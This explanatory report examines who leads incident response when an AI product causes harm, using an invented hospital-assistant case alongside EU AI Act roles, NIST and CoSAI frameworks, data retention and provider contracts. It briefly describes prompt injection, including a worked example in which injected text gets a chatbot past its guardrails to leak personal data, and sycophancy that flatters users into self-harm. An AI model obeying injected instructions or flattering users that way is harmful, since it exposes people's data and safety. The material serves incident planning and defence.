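# Who leads when an AI product causes harm: incident response between model providers, application deployers and enterprise customers

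## The three companies in an AI incident, and what incident response means

Incident response is the organised work of noticing that something has gone wrong with a system, limiting the damage, restoring service and learning from the event. Computer security teams have long experience of it. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the guidance of his employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), back to 1991. AI products make the work harder to organise because the company that people complain to is often using software written by a second company, which often relies on a model trained by a third.

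AI incidents often involve companies in three roles. A model provider develops a foundation model, which is a large AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. It sells access to the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). An application deployer builds a product on that model and supplies it to customers. An enterprise customer uses the product in its own business, and its staff, clients or patients read the outputs.

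In an invented case, a hospital group buys a messaging assistant from a software firm to answer routine messages from patients who have gone home after surgery. The firm designed the screens, wrote the standing instructions that shape the replies and connected the assistant to the hospital's discharge leaflets. A model company's model, which the assistant calls through an API, writes each reply. One evening, nine days after a knee operation, a patient writes that her calf is swollen and sore. The assistant replies that swelling is common after surgery and tells her to rest the leg. She has a blood clot, and by the time she reaches an emergency department it has travelled to her lung.

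The software firm may rent the model through a cloud platform, which runs it on the platform's own machines. This fourth company then holds some of the records and some of the controls. The fifth party is the patient, who deals with the hospital, usually has no contract with the model company, and may not know that it exists. Her complaint therefore starts with the hospital, which is the furthest of these companies from the model.

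That route matters because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a finding by Yan and colleagues (2025) that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. They also point out that the signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, developers and applications, and no single company can see them all.

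### "Provider" and "deployer" in the EU AI Act

European law gives two of these words different meanings. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. The software firm sells the assistant under its own brand, so it is normally a provider, and the hospital group is the deployer.

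| In the example | Role | Usual term under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Software firm | Application deployer | Provider of the AI system; also a "downstream provider" |
| Hospital group | Enterprise customer | Deployer |

The model company is also a provider, but of a model rather than an AI system. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission explains that a model is a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The rules for general-purpose models bind only the model's provider, while the rules for systems also cover deployers, importers and distributors. A cloud platform that only hosts the model therefore seems to have no duties under the model rules, whatever it has agreed to by contract.

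Confusion over the word "deployer" can delay the response to an incident. Suppose the contract between the hospital group and the software firm requires "the deployer" to report an incident within a day. The hospital's IT manager thinks this means the software firm, because it deployed the assistant. The firm's lawyer, with the Act in mind, thinks it means the hospital, so each waits for the other to report the incident.

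These labels can also change after the sale. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market counts as that system's provider, though a contract may allocate the obligations differently. Substantially modifying the system can have the same effect. "High-risk" is a legal class that includes some AI in medical devices, and whether a messaging assistant falls into it depends on what its maker intends it to do. A hospital group that puts its own logo on a high-risk assistant may therefore take on a provider's obligations.

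Fine-tuning, by contrast, seldom makes the software firm the provider of the *model*. The European Commission's rough threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach that today.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the definitions of provider, deployer and general-purpose model but added detail on the companies' duties to each other. When a high-risk system gets a new provider, the previous provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must also agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs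 to comply. The deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ most over events that caused no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm, as does the EU AI Act for a "serious incident". California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers a narrower class of "critical safety incident", such as death or injury following the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the loss of control of a frontier model. Sidhu and colleagues compared these texts and found that none of the regulations among them defines "incident" on its own.

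The patient's clot would meet the first three definitions but not California's. In a variant of this case, a nurse happens to read the exchange ten minutes later and phones the patient, who gets to hospital in time and comes to no harm from the advice. That would still be an incident under the database's definition, but probably not under the OECD's or the EU's.

For incident response, it is better to define an incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system's output or action injures someone or exposes them to injury or loss. The definitions that trigger legal duties are narrower, with good reason, since every report takes time to write and read. But responders have to consider that if a nurse catches one bad reply, the same fault may be affecting replies to other patients that night.

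Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems whether harm from one model that spreads across many products counts as one incident or many. The hospital group sees one injured woman. The software firm, if it has thirty hospital customers, sees a possible fault in thirty places, and the model company may see a change in the model's behaviour across thousands of products. None of them is wrong, but they will have different priorities in the first hour.

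### Attack, misuse and malfunction

NIST's main guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), comes from computer security and takes its definition of an incident from US federal law. An incident is an event in which someone without legal authority puts data or a computer system at risk of exposure, corruption or loss of service, or an event that breaks or threatens to break the law, security policies or acceptable use rules. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker's actions, such as flooding a service with traffic, stealing credentials or planting ransomware.

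In the patient's case, the assistant answered a question fluently, as its makers had intended, but the answer was wrong. Nobody broke in, no data leaked and the service stayed up. A determined lawyer might argue that the wording about breaking the law covers the case, but no security team's alarm would have gone off.

NIST staff have started to work on this gap. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May 2026, proposes two categories. "AI under attack" covers compromises of the AI system's own security, such as stealing the model, poisoning its training data or prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into the text that the model reads). "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that results from the use or failure of AI without any such compromise. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon. Malfunction, which is what happened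 in the patient's case, includes hallucinations (confident false statements) and sycophancy, where a model flatters a user into delusion or self-harm.

Each category has a planned workstream. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety", as Raunak and Cihon put it. That phrase leaves unclear whether the recommendations would cover harm to a single patient with a clot. NIST says the workshop's outcomes will inform future guidelines. The categories and workstreams were still proposals when NIST staff presented them, so companies that write contracts around them can expect the wording to change.

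The division helps with planning, but much less at the start of a response, when the hospital group knows an answer is wrong but not why. The same reply would have been the result of an attack if the patient had pasted in text from a web page that contained hidden instructions. The response has to begin before anyone can say which category the incident belongs to, so security staff and clinical safety staff both have reason to be on the first call.

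### The stages of a response

The traditional incident response life cycle had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, in which responders learn from the incident.

For the hospital assistant, preparation means the companies list the systems they depend on, decide which records to keep and exchange phone numbers that someone answers at night. Detection starts when a nurse, a patient or a monitor notices the bad reply, and includes finding out how many other people received a similar one. Containment stops further harm while the cause is unknown, perhaps by switching the assistant off for questions about symptoms. Recovery restores the service to a state that clinicians are willing to rely on. Learning means changing the product, the contracts or staff training.

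Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the workshop's collection of abstracts, that AI doesn't require a new discipline of incident response. Responders need to apply the same cycle to new assets and new kinds of failure. His examples show how awkward these assets are to handle. To contain an incident, responders may have to choose between stopping an AI agent halfway through a task, rolling back a model version and isolating a store of documents on which other systems depend. To recover, they need the machine-learning engineers who know the model's history, and those engineers may never have taken part in an incident response. In the hospital's case, the engineers also work for another company, which is separated from the hospital by two contracts.

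Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity, in the same NIST collection, agrees that the classical cycle still applies but sees a specific weakness in each phase when AI agents are involved. On forensics, he argues that an investigation fails without a record that lets investigators reproduce what the system did. That record has to be captured before the incident because nobody can create it afterwards. If three companies each keep part of the record, the parts must fit together.

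Nelson and colleagues have moved away from the old loop. It suited a time when incidents were rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. In their 2025 model, preparation is part of running the organisation, and they advise teams to share lessons as soon as they have them, often well before recovery ends. That advice makes sense in a supply chain. If the model company finds the fault on the second day, the software firm's other hospital customers should not have to wait for a final report to hear of it.

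### Command, accountability, reporting and liability

Nelson and colleagues suggest that an organisation consider naming a lead for each incident. They assume a single organisation whose outside suppliers help under contract. They want that contract to state who shares information with whom and who may act on the organisation's behalf. If the hospital group, the software firm and the model company each follow the suggestion and name a lead, the patient's case will have three leads.

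The company in command of an incident response sets its objectives, decides what comes first and keeps track of who is doing what. One company can command the response for the others, or several can do so jointly, as emergency services do under unified command. Command lasts from when the response opens until it closes.

Each company remains accountable for its own part during and after an incident, no matter who directs the response. The model company answers for the model, the software firm for the product around it, and the hospital group for using that product on patients. An incident commander from the hospital can ask for an earlier version of the model, but she cannot install it, and the model company's engineers are still accountable for whether that version is safe to bring back.

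Statutes and regulators assign reporting duties to particular companies, with particular deadlines, and a private agreement about who leads does not by itself transfer those duties. Reporting an incident informs the regulator but does not turn off the assistant. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body for AI safety, warns in his NIST abstract that people often treat information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable, which risks producing mechanisms that suit none of those purposes well.

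The question of who pays takes the longest to settle. Contracts, insurers and courts determine the answer, sometimes years later, from evidence that the responders gathered while they were focused on other tasks.

In the patient's case, the answers could easily be different companies. The hospital group might direct the response because it can reach the other patients by morning. The fault might lie in an instruction that the software firm changed the previous week, the law might require that firm to file the report, and an indemnity might require the model company to pay part of the bill. These answers are compatible, but problems arise when the companies treat one as settling another. If taking charge looks like an admission of fault, every legal department has a reason to advise against it. And if the company at fault has to lead, nobody can lead until an investigation identifies that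 company.

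## What each company can see, change and switch off

Establishing who was at fault can take months, but the companies need only an afternoon to work out what each of them can do, and they can do this before anything goes wrong. Although this doesn't settle who should lead, it narrows the choice, because a leader who can't act or quickly reach someone who can won't prevent much harm.

Suppose again that the software firm has thirty hospital customers. The assistant's retrieved documents are the discharge leaflets it passes to the model with each patient's question. Its tools are functions the model can call, such as one that books an appointment. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and replies for dangerous content.

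| Control or evidence | Who can act | How far it reaches | What it breaks or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and rollback | Model company, for everyone; software firm, for its own product | Thousands of products, or one | Loses fixes that came with the newer version |
| Safety classifiers | Model company; sometimes the cloud platform or software firm | Every product on the model, or one | Blocks some legitimate questions |
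| Account suspension | Model company or cloud platform | Everything the software firm runs on that account | All thirty hospitals lose the assistant at once |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Software firm | One product, or one hospital if the firm keeps separate prompts | Changes answers that were fine |
| Retrieved documents | Hospital group writes them; software firm controls the search | Every reply that draws on the document | The model may answer from its general training instead |
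| Tool permissions | Software firm; hospital group, for access to its own systems | One function, at one hospital or all | Tasks stop halfway |
| Feature switches | Software firm; hospital group, if it has an administrator's switch | One kind of question, at one hospital or all | Patients need another way to get an answer |
| Manual fallback | Hospital group | Its own patients | Nurses' time |
| Request logs | Software firm; whoever runs the model, if they keep logs | Can reveal similar replies to other patients | Privacy; no use if nobody turned logging on |
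| Knowledge of the actual harm | Hospital group | Its own patients | Confidentiality limits what it can share |

The model company has the broadest and least precise controls. It can change replies in thousands of products overnight, but it can't turn off questions about symptoms at just one hospital, and it may not know that the hospital exists. The software firm can act on most of the rows in the table. The hospital group can change very little in the software, but only it can phone the patients and assign a nurse to the message queue.

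Both the software firm and the model company can roll back a model. The software firm can usually request an earlier version by name, as long as the model company still offers it. This affects only one product. If the model company withdraws the new version, every customer using it has to switch, including those whose problems it had fixed.

Account suspension is the control most likely to surprise a hospital. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails questions about suspected violations to the address on the customer's account, and may suspend access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer doesn't respond. The account belongs to the software firm, so if the firm misses the email, thirty hospitals could lose the assistant without warning.

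Many of these actions also disturb the evidence, and a model may answer the same question differently if asked again. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an incident. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists log fields that include the time, the user's identity, the prompt, the reply, the model version, the documents retrieved, any tool calls, and an identifier that links records across services. The software firm could log nearly all of this for the patient's exchange. Without the identifier, which is easy to neglect, someone has to match three companies' logs by time and wording.

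### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI has also tried to divide responsibility between companies. CoSAI (2026) introduced that work by describing how, after many failures, the model provider blames the customer's setup, the cloud platform blames its tenant, and the application's developers blame the model.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers. "AI business and usage" covers governance, regulation and the decision to use AI. "AI information" covers data, including what an agent may read. "AI application" covers the product and its guardrails, "AI platform" covers the service that runs the model, and "AI model provider" covers the model and its training. For the assistant, the hospital group would be responsible for business and usage and for much of the information layer. The software firm would be responsible for the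 application, the cloud platform for the service that runs the model, and the model company for the model.

CoSAI assigns each component within the layers exactly one accountable party, although another company may do the work. In its worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails of a customer service chatbot connected to a database, and the chatbot gives out personal data. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider must limit how far the attack spreads, through measures such as isolating one tenant from another. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may read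 and maintaining incident response procedures.

This is a sensible way to assign repairs, because each of the four companies has something to fix. CoSAI wants responders to ask which layer's controls failed instead of whose fault it is. But answering that still takes an investigation, and the chatbot may be leaking records in the meantime. Someone has to decide whether to take it offline, and correctly stating what each company is accountable for doesn't establish who makes that decision.

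Under the framework, accountability for prompts depends on whether the customer has rented machines, bought a platform to build on, or bought a finished application.

| Kind of prompt | Rented machines | Platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
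| Agent planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Guardrails built into the model | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

An "agentic provider" supplies the software framework on which agents run. In a three-company chain, two of CoSAI's columns apply at once. The hospital group has bought a finished application and the software firm has bought a platform, so "customer" means the hospital group in one column and the software firm in the other. If the knee surgery leaflet is out of date, the software firm is accountable for it under "finished application", even though the hospital's clinicians wrote it. Under "platform", accountability is shared, which breaks CoSAI's own rule of one party per component. The companies would do better to list their actual documents and put a name next to each.

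For AI agents, CoSAI ties accountability to autonomy, which it grades from L0, where agents only provide information, to L5, where they make decisions across several domains that people review afterwards. At L0 and L1, a person starts every action, and the user or the user's organisation is mainly accountable. At L2 and L3, a person approves the agent's plans or watches it work, and accountability for its behaviour shifts to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer shares that accountability with the agentic provider, but the customer's organisation still has to set the agent's limits and decide when a human steps in. In CoSAI's example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm, the platform supplier is accountable for the engine that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the developer for what the agent can agree to, and the firm for the business rules.

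If a nurse asks the hospital's assistant for each draft and sends it herself, the assistant is at about L1 and the hospital is mainly accountable. If the assistant replies to patients unaided, it is closer to L4, and the suppliers are largely accountable for its behaviour. In an emergency, though, the hospital's role grows as the assistant becomes more autonomous. No nurse has read the reply before the patient does, so the patient or a clinician treating her will probably be the first to notice an error. If a company used the L4 rule to decide who leads the response, it would put the suppliers in charge even though they may be the last to hear about the incident.

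### Accountability without command

CoSAI raises the question of command in the sample prompts it suggests for using the responsibility framework. The reader gives an AI system the document, tells it to act as a governance expert and describes the chatbot leak. The reader then asks it who owns each stage of the response and tells it to "create an incident command structure with primary/support roles". The command structure is therefore whatever the AI system writes, so three companies using the same prompts could each get a different one.

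The framework's example table of human interventions also includes an incident commander, who has authority to halt an agent after a safety violation, with a response time of about ten seconds. CoSAI doesn't specify which company employs this person. Ten seconds is too short for a hospital to phone its supplier, so either the hospital needs its own switch or the halt has to be automatic. CoSAI makes application developers responsible for building override mechanisms and organisations accountable for override policies and training, which is consistent with the hospital having its own switch. For agents at L4 and above, CoSAI also calls for kill switch tests every month or after each deployment.

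The organisation using the system has a duty to maintain incident response procedures, which is the closest thing to a choice of leader. The customer's governance role under CoSAI also includes making sure that incident plans exist and assign accountability across every layer. On a generous reading, these duties favour the hospital group as leader. But writing a plan gives the hospital no authority over the model company's engineers, and CoSAI leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

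The earlier incident response framework includes an example responsibility matrix. It makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline, while an AI engineer carries out both. The engineers are accountable for the technical investigation and the legal team for external communications. The matrix depends on all these people having the same employer. A commander from the hospital has no engineer who can take the model offline. She can take only the assistant offline, which protects her hospital's patients but not patients elsewhere.

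One short paragraph in the CoSAI framework does divide responsibilities between companies. It makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and standard guardrails, and leaves prompts, application filters and incident detection to "consumers". Consumers include both application developers and the organisations that use their products, so either the software firm or the hospital group could assume that the other is watching for bad replies.

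Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose a different rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. An organisation should take on a task when it has the information and ability to act constructively, or has substantially more of them than others in the chain. They wrote the rule for managing risk, mainly at model developers, but it works well when applied to each row of the table of controls. Under it, the hospital traces the patients, the software firm changes the prompt, and the model company tests the model. The rule doesn't choose a leader either, since each company is best placed to do a different task, but it does at least focus on what a company can do, which responders can check during an incident.

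### Who runs the model

Each company's controls depend on how requests reach the model. When the software firm calls the model company's own API, the model company runs the model and can inspect whatever data it retains under its settings. When requests go through a cloud platform, the platform may run the model and have that access instead, or it may only handle the billing.

| Route | Who processes the requests | What the model company can see |
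|---|---|---|
| Model company's own API | Model company | Whatever it retains |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No customer content |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Retained content stays with Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Whatever it retains |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Whatever it retains, including flagged content |
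| Models that Microsoft hosts itself | Microsoft | No logs or content |
| Open weights on a customer's own machines | The customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |

A customer that buys a model through a cloud company can't assume that the cloud company has the records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists two routes through Google Cloud. Google processes the data on one, and Anthropic processes it on the other. Amazon sells both Bedrock, where AWS is the processor, and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the processor.

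The split is similar on Microsoft's AI platforms, which Microsoft has described as running entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to model providers and no sharing of logs. Microsoft says its real-time filters cover both base and fine-tuned models, and that customers can configure the thresholds. Claude is an exception. Customers can choose to host it on Azure or on Anthropic's infrastructure (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*), but even on Azure, Anthropic operates the model and processes the data (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*). Automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety team. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, bans the use of Claude through Foundry because of how that route handles data.

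On Bedrock, AWS deploys each provider's models in accounts that the provider can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If the hospital's assistant ran there, the model company could test its model for the same fault, but it couldn't look up what the assistant had told the patient. The hospital would need the software firm's logs, which might not exist. Bedrock can save full requests and replies to the AWS customer's account, but this feature is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

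These arrangements can change before a contract comes up for renewal. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to let AWS share their prompts and replies with Anthropic. By November, the document had replaced this requirement with review by AWS alone, and AWS no longer shared content with any model provider. If the hospital had written its incident plan in June and not updated it, the plan would have sent investigators to Anthropic instead of AWS in November.

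### Evidence under zero data retention

Many businesses ask for zero data retention, under which the model company stores no prompts or replies once it has answered. They have good reasons, especially in medicine and banking, but after an incident the model company can't give investigators a record of the exchange.

Even under the standard settings, the model provider may have no record of a conversation. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. If the patient complains six weeks after her clot, the log has probably been deleted, so a request to preserve it needs to go out early. Whether the hospital has a right to the log depends on the contracts. Anthropic keeps no conversation content from its API by default, except for a few advanced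 models, including Fable 5, for which Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days.

The exceptions help more with investigating misuse than malfunction. Anthropic says it may keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, even under zero retention, and that it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Those systems look for things like cyberattacks and attempts to make biological weapons, so they would probably not flag a polite but mistaken reply about a swollen calf. The model company could then keep a nurse's odd question about toxins for two years but have no record of the patient who was hurt.

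Turning retention on may not solve this. On Bedrock, AWS keeps prompts and replies from the Fable models for up to 30 days, but it keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. A software firm that ran the assistant on Opus 4.8 would have to turn on its own logging.

Newer schemes store the evidence with the customer. OpenAI was testing one, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it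 and decides whether to share anything. Anthropic followed with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which monitoring data can sit in the customer's own cloud account and warnings go directly to the customer.

In both schemes, "the customer" is normally the company with the model account. For the assistant, that is the software firm, so the hospital group would still have to ask. The model company would also be unable to search past replies, which is its best way of finding out whether other products had given the same bad advice. It would have to reproduce the fault by testing or ask each customer to search.

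The change has also opened a temporary gap, because Anthropic is introducing its safeguards in phases and eligible customers on Bedrock have zero retention until the end of December 2026. Anthropic says this interim offer is for customers' internal applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers under agreed terms. During this period, if an eligible customer hasn't turned on its own logs, the only copy of a harmful exchange may be on the screen of the person who received it. A hospital that learns of such a case should ask the patient for a screenshot.

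### Fine-tuned models and open weights

A software firm that fine-tunes the model can change more of the system, but it also has more to explain after an incident. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and customisation, and the application developer responsible for doing it. That is awkward if the firm trained the model on its own examples of nurses' replies and some were too reassuring, because the model company would be accountable for a fault in the firm's data. The firm can go back to an earlier fine-tuned version or to the original model. The model company can stop serving the original or any fine-tuned version, but correcting the original won't improve a fine-tuned version until the firm trains it again.

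One useful test is to ask both versions the patient's question several times. If only the fine-tuned model gives the dangerous answer, the training examples are the likely cause. OpenAI keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it, and fine-tuning isn't eligible for zero retention, so the training examples may be available even when the conversations are not. The firm has to make sure nobody deletes them.

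With open weights, the model company publishes the model for others to download and run, and it can't recall those copies. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it may not know who has the faulty one, and it has no user accounts to suspend. If AWS hosts an open model on Bedrock, AWS can withdraw access there, but not to copies elsewhere.

The CoSAI responsibility framework gives two answers on who is responsible for guardrails when a customer runs a model on rented machines. Its table of prompts assigns the guardrails built into the model to the model provider. Its description of the arrangement, which uses open models such as Llama as an example, makes the customer completely responsible for safety and all guardrails. The description is more useful during an incident because the model provider, which may well have trained the model badly, can't change the copy the customer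 is running.

Some parts of incident response are also easier when the software firm runs the model itself. The firm can keep the old version indefinitely and return to it without asking anyone, and investigators can test the exact model that answered the patient. Two companies have to coordinate the immediate response instead of three. But if the firm has installed the model on each hospital's own servers, it must replace thirty copies, and any hospital it can't reach will keep using the faulty one.

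## What current AI contracts say about incidents

A software firm that rents its model instead of running its own copy depends on what the model company has agreed to do. Two contracts matter for the hospital's assistant, one between the model company and the software firm and one between the software firm and the hospital group. The hospital group and the model company usually have no contract with each other.

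### Standard terms from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standard terms for business customers. The "customer" is again the software firm that holds the account. Each company's terms consist of a main agreement, a data processing addendum that covers personal data, and extra terms for particular services.

OpenAI's (2025) data processing addendum took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI last updated its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November. For OpenAI's main agreement, the table below uses the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers, which the government approved on 30 April 2026, has the same wording on outputs and public statements as the May 2025 version, and the same basic liability cap. Those clauses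 have therefore probably changed little, but a firm that signs now should check the current text.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect for each customer when it accepts them or first uses the service. Updates normally apply 30 days after Anthropic posts them. The terms incorporate Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* and *Service Specific Terms*.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
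|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | Customer alone is responsible for using them and checking their accuracy | Customer must judge whether they suit its use, and warn users to check facts |
| What the provider must report | Breaches of personal data | Breaches of personal data |
| Provider's deadline | "Without undue delay" | 48 hours after becoming aware |
| What the customer must report | Unauthorised access to the account or service | A compromised account, or an attack that may harm the service |
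| Customer's deadline | Promptly | Promptly |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement; breach of the agreement or policies; "Security Emergency" | Risk to the service; breach of the law or usage rules by the customer or any user; legal bar; higher costs; loss of a vendor |
| Warning of suspension | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless it is too urgent | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no promise to do so first |
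| Access to logs after an incident | No specific right | No specific right |
| Duty to cooperate | On data protection and legal claims | On data breaches and legal claims; customer must also answer questions about its use |
| Confidentiality | Prompts and replies are the customer's confidential information | Same |
| Public statements | Neither side may discuss the relationship without written permission | Anthropic may name the customer unless it opts out |
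| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its application, its prompts and replies, or use that breaches the agreement | Claims about its inputs or data, or use that breaks the usage rules |
| Liability cap | Payments over 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees over 12 months, except for indemnities |

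Using a model through a cloud platform adds another contract. In its service-specific terms, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and requires customers there to follow the platform's policies and agreements. A software firm that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore also has to read AWS's terms to find out who can cut off its access.

### No clause appoints a leader

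Neither company's terms name anyone to lead a joint response to an incident. The closest clauses cover lawsuits. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a claim, and both sets of terms give the company making that promise control of the defence. That company chooses the lawyers, sets the strategy and negotiates any settlement, but the indemnified party can refuse a settlement that would require it to admit liability.

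If the patient sues OpenAI and the software firm has to indemnify it, OpenAI's agreement gives the firm "sole control" of OpenAI's defence. This control begins only after she files a claim, perhaps a year after someone had to decide whether to switch off the assistant. It also goes to the company that is paying, which may not be the one best placed to protect other patients.

Both agreements also require a period of informal talks before either side can take a dispute to arbitration, which is 45 days for Anthropic and 60 for OpenAI. These periods are reasonable for a dispute about money, but too long for a hospital that wants an earlier version of the model restored by the next morning.

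An incident commander at the software firm can't act on the model company's behalf either, because under OpenAI's agreement the two companies are independent contractors and neither is the other's agent.

Even reaching the right person could be difficult. Both companies ask for formal notices in writing and list an email address for them, but neither notice clause gives a phone number. Under Anthropic's terms, a notice takes effect only when the other side receives it. Notices to the software firm can go to the email address on its account.

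### A data breach triggers notice, but a harmful reply doesn't

Anthropic's 48-hour deadline applies to a "Security Breach", which it defines as a failure of its own security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of customers' personal data. OpenAI's definition is similar but also covers breaches at its subcontractors and at other companies acting for it.

No data leaked in the patient's case, so neither definition covers the reply. These clauses don't require the model company to warn the software firm, even if its own tests found the fault a week earlier. They require the firm to report a stolen password to the model company promptly, but they don't require it to report the patient's injury.

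A lawsuit doesn't guarantee that OpenAI and the software firm will tell each other about an incident. OpenAI's agreement requires a company seeking indemnity to give prompt written notice of a claim, meaning a legal proceeding filed by a third party. If the patient sues OpenAI, and OpenAI wants the firm to cover the claim, OpenAI has to tell the firm. If she sues only the firm, the clause gives it no reason to tell OpenAI, because OpenAI has promised no indemnity for injuries.

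OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum (OpenAI, 2024) leaves the same gap. It applies to customers that handle patient data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. OpenAI promises to report improper uses or disclosures of patient data, along with security incidents, "promptly after discovery", but this doesn't cover a mistaken reply about a blood clot. The addendum requires the software firm to test the service for accuracy in its own use and to tell the hospital about any limitations of the output. These duties could prevent an incident, but they don't require anyone to report one. The addendum also limits API customers to zero retention, so OpenAI would have no record of the exchange to investigate.

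The standard data addenda also fit the hospital's case poorly because they are not written for customers who routinely send health data. Anthropic's lists "None" for the "special categories" of personal data that customers will send. This European legal term includes health data. OpenAI's is based on the assumption that sensitive data will arrive only if a user includes it unexpectedly. The hospital's assistant would send health data with almost every message, so the software firm would need different terms before selling the product to any hospital.

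A provider can also change its model without telling customers. OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and they then have five business days to choose to leave. That promise might not cover an update that made the assistant more reassuring about swollen calves, since the assistant could still do everything it did before.

OpenAI's terms for US government customers come closest to imposing a duty to report harmful outputs. An addendum for services approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud software, requires customers to monitor content and to notify OpenAI if they detect "notable spikes on high severity abuse". The two sides must then discuss the problem in good faith. This is a useful precedent because it requires notice even without a data breach. However, it sets no deadline and requires only the customer to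 give notice. It also would not cover one patient with a clot, since a single case is not a spike and, on an ordinary reading, is not abuse.

Anthropic's duty to give notice has narrowed. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required each side to tell the other promptly if it suspected a breach of the other's confidential information, and to help limit the damage. The current confidentiality clause has no such duty. If an attacker stole the software firm's system prompt from Anthropic but no personal data, the old clause would have required notice, but the current data addendum would not.

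One term in the data addendum would work well for harmful outputs. Under it, Anthropic's notice of a breach, or its response to one, doesn't count as an admission of fault, so its lawyers have less reason to hold back a warning.

### Confidentiality slows down an investigation

Both companies treat prompts and replies as the software firm's confidential information, so the firm can show the patient's exchange to the model company, which may need to see it. The rules make it harder to send information the other way, to the hospital.

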